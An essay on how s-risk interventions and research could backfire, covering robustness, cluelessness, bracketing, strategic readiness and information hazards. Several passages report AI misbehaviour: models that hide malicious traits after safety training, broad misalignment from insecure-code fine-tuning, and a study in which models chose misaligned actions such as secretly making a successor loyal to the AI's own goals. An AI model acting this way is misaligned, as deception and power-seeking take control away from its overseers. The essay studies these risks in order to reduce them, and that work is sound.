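### Two tests of robustness

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni calls an intervention robust if the case for it does not depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, including ones nobody has discovered yet. He credits Anni Leskelä with the framework, which starts from the variable an intervention is meant to change, such as how often AI systems have malicious traits.

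An intervention is *outcome-robust* if changing the variable it targets in the intended direction would do more good than harm. It is *implementation-robust* if it changes the variable in that direction without side effects that outweigh the gain. DiGiovanni warns that people easily check one of these and forget the other.

His example of doubt about the outcome is whether it is better for humans or for misaligned AI to settle space. He finds the answer unclear because the two could differ in so many ways. His examples of doubt about implementation concern AI safety work, which might make AI companies complacent and so raise the chance that AI disempowers humanity. Safety work might also raise the risk of extinction from something else, such as a war between great powers with new weapons.

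The table applies the two tests to four kinds of work.

| Work | Doubt about the outcome | Doubt about implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The people whom the AI obeys may be cruel or indifferent | Partial success may produce near misses |
| Removing malicious traits | Little, since few moral views favour malice | Training may hide the trait without removing it |
| Safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) | People outside the bargain may not benefit | Milder conflicts may invite higher demands |
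| Moral circle expansion | People may create more of the minds they care about | Campaigns may provoke opponents |

Removing malicious traits does best on the first test. It does less well on the second, because some models that seemed safe after such training misbehaved when a prompt resembled their training data.

### Common ways of backfiring

A project can cause harm by affecting something it was not trying to change. For example, people who want to relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets might encourage space settlement. DiGiovanni points out that settlers would also gain the power to cause suffering on a larger scale. He thinks it would be more robust to make future people more willing to help such animals if they settle space anyway.

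Advocates of suffering-focused ethics face a similar problem. Some of the people they persuade might do harm by trying to prevent as much suffering as they can while relying on a flawed picture of the world. DiGiovanni therefore wants advocates to teach caution along with the moral view.

A project can also do more harm by partly succeeding than by failing completely. Alignment may follow this pattern, with near misses most likely at a moderate level of effort. Two projects that each look good can combine badly. DiGiovanni notes that if advocates persuade developers to build an AI that cares about every animal and digital mind, and a training error makes it seek their suffering, it could cause far more suffering than the same error in an AI trained to care about fewer beings.

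Campaigns may also provoke opponents to respond. Rival campaigns over space settlement may cancel each other out, but if a campaign leads opponents to form a lasting organisation where none existed, it sets back its own cause. DiGiovanni suggests that groups with different values agree to pursue their goals in ways that do less harm to one another. This works only if each group can trust the others to keep the agreement.

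Finally, longtermists look for changes that persist, but an early policy may turn out to be harmful and hard to undo. Suppose a rule has a 60% chance of cutting suffering by 10 units and a 40% chance of raising it by 12, so that it cuts suffering by 1.2 units on average. If reviewers later repealed the rule half the time when it was harmful and never when it was helpful, the average cut would rise to 3.6. If they repealed it half the time in either case, the average cut would fall to 0.6. Making a policy easy to reverse therefore helps only if reviewers can tell whether it is working.

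### The argument that longtermists are clueless

Researchers can try to guard against known dangers, but there are probably others that nobody has thought of. Some philosophers conclude that altruists are often *clueless*, meaning they cannot say which option is best once they count all the consequences.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate the problem with a case from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem much better because they save lives. But saving lives may increase the population, which could speed up economic growth or use up resources, and these later effects could matter far more than the lives saved.

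In their simplified version, future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they don't. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for a wish and between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for nets.

| Who is affected | Value of donating to nets | Value of donating to wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Child at risk of malaria | 10 | 0 |
| Critically ill child | 0 | 1 |
| Future generations | −70 to 5 | 5 |
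| Total | −60 to 15 | 6 |

The nets are better if they keep the chance of running out below 36% and worse if they raise it above that, but the donor has no good way to tell which is true.

Kollin and colleagues describe such beliefs with *imprecise probabilities*, a set of probability estimates that fit the evidence rather than a single one. One option is better than another only if it is at least as good on every estimate in the set and better on at least one. If neither is better, the donor may choose either. Someone whose estimates for the invented project at the start run from 50% to 65% may therefore launch it or drop it. Cluelessness does not favour doing nothing, because nobody knows that doing nothing is better.

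If people use their best guess because they have to choose anyway, their decision can depend on where they start the range, and they may have no good reason for starting it there. The midpoint of 50% and 65% is 57.5%, at which the project cuts suffering by 0.65 units. If a colleague starts the range at 40%, the midpoint falls to 52.5% and the project adds 0.45 units. Rejecting imprecise probabilities does not remove the problem either; *Simplifying cluelessness* (Trammell 2019) describes it formally without them.

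### How longtermists respond

MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves accept that people may be unsure how much good longtermist work does, but doubt that any reasonable uncertainty undermines the case for it. Kollin and colleagues quote their claim that no reasonable set of estimates would include a figure as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk, and consider it overconfident. The claim is also about lives saved, so people who put suffering first could accept it and still not know whether the future that follows would contain more suffering or less.

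Another response, from DiGiovanni's guide to s-risks, is to try to influence near-term events that could put the world into a lasting good or bad state. Kollin and colleagues reply that people can know which state is better without knowing how to bring it about. In examples they take from the philosopher Simon Friederich, cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research meant to prevent pandemics might help someone build a biological weapon.

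They add that people know there are possibilities they have not thought of. A careful person might group these as "something else" and give them a probability, but there is no principled way to choose the number. A wide range of numbers seems reasonable, so the range for the total effect is wide too. DiGiovanni (2025) similarly argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that we cannot trust our intuitive comparisons of strategies to account precisely enough for factors we are unaware of. This is more sceptical than his guide, where he thought focusing on lasting states would make the problem less severe.

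The argument is strongest against confident claims about the distant future and weaker where a danger is well understood and the remedy is simple. When OpenAI's researchers accidentally reversed the sign of a model's reward, for example, they could be confident that correcting the sign would improve that model. A critic could call the value of this fix indeterminate only by appealing to its remote effects, but such effects can make the value of any choice indeterminate, including everyday ones.

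### Bracketing

Kollin and colleagues propose that people set aside, or *bracket*, the effects they are clueless about and base their decision on the rest. In the donation case, the donor ignores the effect on future generations, compares 10 with 1 and pays for the nets.

One of two versions of the idea, *bottom-up bracketing*, sets aside each person for whom it is unclear which option is better. This can go wrong when the effect on each person is unclear but the combined effect is clear. Suppose option A gives Ana 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Carl, depending on an event that nobody can predict. Option B gives Ana nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man would get nothing under A. B always does more good, by 20 units to 11. But nobody can say which option is better for Ben or for Carl, so bottom-up bracketing ignores them both and chooses A because it is better for Ana.

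*Top-down bracketing* uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Here it is clear for all three together, so this version favors B. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing for this reason. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), an essay written under the pseudonym Impartial Partially, returns to the first version and presents it as a "person-centered" response to cluelessness.

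Both versions can rank options in a circle, with B above A, C above B and A above C. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might keep trading and end up with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues show how to avoid this by judging whole plans instead of single choices, but they are not sure their solution is the best one. They suspect it may fail to recommend gathering information even when doing so seems clearly sensible. This would be a serious problem for organisations working on s-risks, because much of their work is research.

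### Does bracketing favour near-term causes?

Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes over longtermist ones, because people are usually more clueless about the distant future than about the next few years. A donor who accepted this might move money from research on AI conflict to malaria nets. Three of the paper's four authors listed the Center on Long-Term Risk as their affiliation, so the conclusion is awkward for their own organisation.

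But near-term effects can be unclear too. In *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, DiGiovanni (2025) thinks people could be clueless about many efforts to help animals. If people eat less meat, fewer animals live on farms, but farmland may return to forest and support many more wild animals, whose lives may be miserable. The change is good if we consider only farm animals, but may be bad if we consider only wild ones. If no larger group makes the comparison clear, top-down bracketing gives no answer.

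Some work on AI also concerns the near term. A person who expects AI to endanger people within ten years cannot set that danger aside as remote, though they still need to know that their work reduces it. Bracketing may also support some protections for existing AI systems. If letting a model end abusive conversations might help the model and cannot harm it, the measure is better for the model on any estimates that give it some chance of being able to suffer. Bracketing could then favour the measure without settling whether software can feel, provided that users lose almost nothing.

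The Center continued its longtermist work after the paper came out in September 2025. It still prioritized model personas and safe Pareto improvements in its plans for 2026.

### Targeted work

Projects can reduce the risk of backfire by changing only a few things that researchers understand well, since each additional change could cause accidental harm. DiGiovanni's guide lists several relatively robust projects of this kind, including designing AI to avoid destructive conflict or near misses, improving security at AI companies, and studying how future civilisations might behave.

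Targeted work depends heavily on a particular account of how the harm would arise, and such accounts often leave out something important. A narrowly aimed project can also have broad effects. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code changed its behavior well beyond coding, and training meant to make a model safer could also have wider effects than intended. Developers would need to test for changes in behavior that seems unrelated to the trait they wanted to change.

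This approach has most clearly influenced the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose two main agendas each concern a few features of AI systems. The center has also looked for ways its own proposals could backfire. According to its 2025 review, it now better understands when promoting SPIs might undermine them.

### Broad work

Broad work tries to reduce conditions that could contribute to many s-risks, much as not smoking lowers the risk of many diseases. Sadistic leaders, indifference to suffering, and hostility between great powers are plausible risk factors for mass suffering. Vinding recommends judging policies by their effect on proxies like these, since nobody can measure future suffering directly.

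Risk factors may be worse in combination. Suppose the worst outcome requires three independent conditions, each with a 20% chance. The chance of all three is then 0.8%, and reducing each condition's chance to 15% would lower it to about 0.34%. Vinding therefore suggests keeping many risk factors at a fairly safe level instead of trying to eliminate one of them. This approach also makes it easier to cooperate with people who want peace or stable democracy for other reasons.

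Broad work doesn't require a detailed prediction of how an s-risk would happen, but it affects many things at once, so its side effects are harder to trace. For example, greater international cooperation might prevent an AI arms race, but it might also help governments agree on permanent rules that ignore animals. Improving a proxy can also stop advancing the real goal. A campaign that measured compassion by surveys might get kinder answers without changing how people act.

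DiGiovanni does not think deep uncertainty clearly favours either targeted or broad work. He suggests promoting a norm against risking immense suffering. He also suggests preparing future people to reduce s-risks themselves, because they will know more than we do, though they may have less time to act. The Center for Reducing Suffering takes a similar approach to this preparation in its tentative compromise on AI, which puts recruitment and training first.

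### Waiting until conditions are right

A third approach is to develop an intervention but not use it until there is good reason to think it will help. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls its research on this *strategic readiness*. In its February 2025 plans, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook described this as a new agenda about when and how interventions robustly reduce s-risks. The methods include planning for different scenarios, modelling an intervention's effects, and "nearcasting", which means working out what to do if powerful AI arrives in a world much like today's.

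The hypothetical project shows why waiting can be worthwhile. Suppose researchers can study whether the project would help, get the right answer 70% of the time, and launch it only if the answer is yes.

| Policy | Result if *p* is 50% | Result if *p* is 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 1 unit worse | 2.3 units better |
| Study first, then decide | 1.7 units better | 3.3 units better |
| Study first, with an even chance that it is then too late | 0.9 units better | 1.6 units better |

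Studying first gives a positive result throughout the range, even with a 50% chance of missing the opportunity. With that chance of missing it, though, someone who thinks *p* is 65% would do better to launch now. The figures also hold only if the researchers know how reliable their study is. Someone worried about undiscovered dangers will doubt that they do, since a study may overlook the same things the original plan did.

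An organisation that waits also needs to decide in advance what it is waiting for. For SPIs, a sensible condition might be that developers can check how an AI would bargain in a serious dispute. Without an observable condition, the organisation could wait indefinitely, or grow impatient and persuade itself that the right moment had come.

By the end of 2025, the Center had developed frameworks for deciding when to intervene and was using them mainly to support its work on personas and SPIs. In 2026 it planned to study how that work might backfire, identify what conditions would let others adopt it safely, and watch for signs that the time was right. It hoped to hire a conceptual researcher for this agenda.

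Much of this research is not public, so it is hard to tell how much it has changed the Center's decisions. Every 2026 item on its research page concerns personas or SPIs. The Center's modest requests to AI companies are consistent with it not yet being sure when a stronger intervention would be safe.

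## Information that is risky to publish

Publishing research on s-risks can also backfire. Researchers study what makes threats effective and how an AI might come to want suffering, and other people and AI systems may learn from what they write.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. He catalogues many ways this can happen but does not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are.

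### How s-risk research could cause harm

A general idea can help someone do harm even without detailed instructions. Bostrom calls this an *idea hazard*, and his example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can also be dangerous, because an enemy then doesn't have to search through many options to find the most damaging ones.

Both hazards apply to s-risk research. A ranked list of the threats that would work best against a compassionate AI would help people who want to make those threats as well as people who want to prevent them. A general statement that an AI might use threats reveals much less, since extortion is already familiar. Trying to suppress an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

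Information can also change how agents bargain. Bostrom uses the term *commitment hazard* for the risk that learning something makes it harder to commit to a course of action. A driver in a game of Chicken can win by putting on a blindfold, because his opponent knows he can no longer swerve at the last moment. Likewise, blackmail cannot work until the victim hears about the threat. Knowledge can also reduce cooperation. Chupilkin's agents, for example, fought more often once they knew how long their game would last.

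AI systems might learn from research on AI bargaining to lock in demands early, or to demand more because they expect a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) to make any conflict less harmful. But SPIs can't be kept secret, because they only work if rivals recognise them.

The remaining danger is that AI systems learn bad behaviour from text about it. This comes closest to what Bostrom calls an *information system hazard*, in which an input makes a computer system behave badly. His examples in 2011 were mostly computer viruses and attacks on networks. Today, a published warning about deceptive AI might make a language model trained on it more likely to deceive. Fiction might have the same effect, although Bostrom's definition covers only true information.

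### Does writing about misbehaving AI make AI misbehave?

In 2025 the researcher Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment". In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled study of it. They trained four versions of a small language model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied the text about AI in the training data. For one version, they removed most discussion of AI, along with stories about evil machines. For two others, they added AI-written documents, about 1% of the text, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation behaves badly (for one version) or well (for the other).

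The models then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do. Each question offered one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as secretly making a successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to new situations.

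| What the model read about AI | Misaligned answers, matching questions | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices by 14 and 18 percentage points, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models somewhat worse. The extra documents about bad behaviour raised the rate only from 45% to 51% on matching questions and left it unchanged on the others. A model answering at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so this rise is weak evidence that the model had learned to prefer bad behaviour.

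Adding examples of good AI behaviour helped far more than removing examples of bad behaviour. Many of the added documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so they also discuss misbehaviour. People who write about dangerous AI may therefore do more good by also describing how an AI should act in the same situation than by avoiding the subject.

The researchers next gave all four models the same further training as assistants. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one initially trained on ordinary text still gave misaligned answers 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about AI behaving well. The model trained on extra documents about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of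 it, and they cite similar findings from 2025 about toxic text. But documents about bad behaviour had a lasting bad effect on some versions that were trained on them only near the end of their initial training.

These models were far weaker than the leading ones, and the researchers did not repeat the runs because each took about 20,000 hours of computing on an H100 chip. The models chose between two written answers, which reveals little about what a capable system would do when it can act. The further training left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use. Most importantly for s-risks, the questions concerned behaviour such as deception and seeking power, and the study did not test whether training on text about threats or cruelty makes an AI more likely to use them.

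The amount of text matters too. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists 140 research outputs on its website. If each contained 20,000 tokens, they would total 2.8 million, about one two-thousandth of the 5.5 billion tokens of documents that Tice and colleagues added. Copies and discussions would increase the total, and Tice and colleagues do not know whether a fixed amount of text could influence a much larger model. Still, their results give little reason to withhold ordinary s-risk research for fear of its effect on training.

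AI companies can also do more about this danger than authors can. OpenAI researchers accept in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) that writing about AI risk could shape how AI agents expect to behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained models on documents explaining how the models should behave and why, before the usual training in good behaviour. Anthropic reports that adding these documents reduced misaligned behaviour by AI agents at every amount of usual training tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. A company can choose such documents, and filter out harmful ones, without asking thousands of writers to stay silent.

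### When one researcher can decide for everyone

When several researchers know a dangerous result, any one of them can publish it, even if most think it should stay private. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this makes harmful publication too likely, even if everyone has good intentions and nobody is biased. This is because the person who publishes will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

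In their model, each of *N* people estimates the value of an action with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is actually harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose the errors in researchers' estimates of the value of publishing are normally distributed, and publishing would do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors. Each researcher then has about a 15.9% chance of thinking publication beneficial.

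| Researchers who could publish | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |

These figures assume that the researchers make independent mistakes. People in a small field often read the same papers and share the same assumptions, so the real chance may rise more slowly as their number grows. But those shared assumptions could also lead them all to the same mistake, which comparing opinions would not reveal.

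Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this situation share their reasoning or defer to a group decision. If the five researchers in the table followed a majority vote, the chance of harmful publication would fall from 57.8% to about 3%. When discussion would reveal the secret, each person could instead consider whether a majority of those able to publish would approve.

Letting any reviewer block a paper causes the opposite problem, because it suppresses much useful work. If publication were as beneficial as it was harmful in the previous example, each of the five researchers would have an 84.1% chance of recognising this. All five would agree only 42% of the time, but a majority would approve publication about 97% of the time.

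Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice to defer to others. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the advice. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that extra boldness was useful. Neither reply shows how cautious a small research field should be today. The case for deferring is strongest when publication cannot be undone and the people consulted include some who would benefit from openness.

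### What organisations publish and withhold

The Center on Long-Term Risk publishes a lot, but it says in its 2025 review that much of its research on strategic readiness (when and how to intervene safely) "remains non-public". It has released a memo summarising part of this work but does not say in the review whether it considers the rest dangerous. Researchers also leave work unpublished because it is unfinished or too rough for outsiders to follow.

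The Center gives a clearer reason for keeping its benchmark of AI research on SPIs private. According to DiGiovanni, it takes seriously the concern that the benchmark could help advance general conceptual reasoning, which has both good and harmful uses. By default, the Center will therefore not give the benchmark to AI companies as a training target. Some tasks require a model to reproduce known results that the Center has not published. Keeping these results private also makes the test more reliable, because a model cannot have memorised them.

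Other work circulates among a limited group. The Center invites potential collaborators on its tests of bargaining behaviour to a private code repository. In 2025 it summarised earlier internal work for colleagues who study acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about one another.

Tice and colleagues released their models and about 11 billion tokens of AI-written documents, including those about AI behaving badly. They acknowledged that someone could use the method to make an AI behave worse, but judged the effect modest and thought that anyone who wanted a misaligned model had simpler ways to get one.

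### The cost of secrecy

If research stays private, outsiders cannot check whether an intervention is as tractable as its supporters claim. A small difference in a project's chance of success can determine whether it does more good than harm. Donors who cannot see the evidence have to trust the people asking for money, who may honestly overrate their own work.

Errors also last longer when fewer people can look for them. If each reader has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, four colleagues have about a 19% chance of finding it, while 60 readers have about a 95% chance. The unilateralist's curse follows the same formula, but here the formula is a reason for openness, because one careful reader is enough. DiGiovanni credits Lukas Finnveden with noticing that a published SPI algorithm is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback too freely. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation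 prompting, which others had already published, could leave hidden misalignment.

Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to classified information gives insiders status and power, and that openness leads to better results even in military research. Bostrom also warns that able researchers may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of damaging their reputations. A field that studies astronomical suffering and keeps its strongest arguments private may have particular trouble recruiting such researchers.

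The main argument for secrecy is that an organisation can publish a document later but cannot withdraw it once it is public. If the organisation waits, however, AI companies may make the relevant decisions before they see the research. The case for withholding is strongest for specific findings about which threats would work, since people can defend against threats in general without knowing which ones work best. It is weakest for methods such as SPIs, because other parties must understand these methods to use them.

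### Between publishing and withholding

Reviewing work before release can catch some dangerous details without hiding the whole result. After two studies that some people feared could help develop biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for easily misused information and to seek outside advice. An s-risk organisation could do the same, with at least one reviewer from outside its circle and a majority vote instead of giving each reviewer a veto.

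Researchers can also agree on rules before anyone acts. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975. Agreement was easier because the researchers could identify one another. A student who independently finds a dangerous idea may not know whom to consult, so organisations that work on s-risks would need to offer a confidential contact.

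When a paper is worth publishing, researchers can leave out the most harmful examples and describe the rest in general terms. Bostrom notes that a vivid account can provoke reactions that a dry one does not. If a proposal's value depends on details that must stay private, a funder could pay an independent expert to examine them in confidence and report on the quality of the reasoning. Organisations could also list the subjects of their unpublished work and the reason for withholding each, so that donors could tell whether a piece was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was unfinished.
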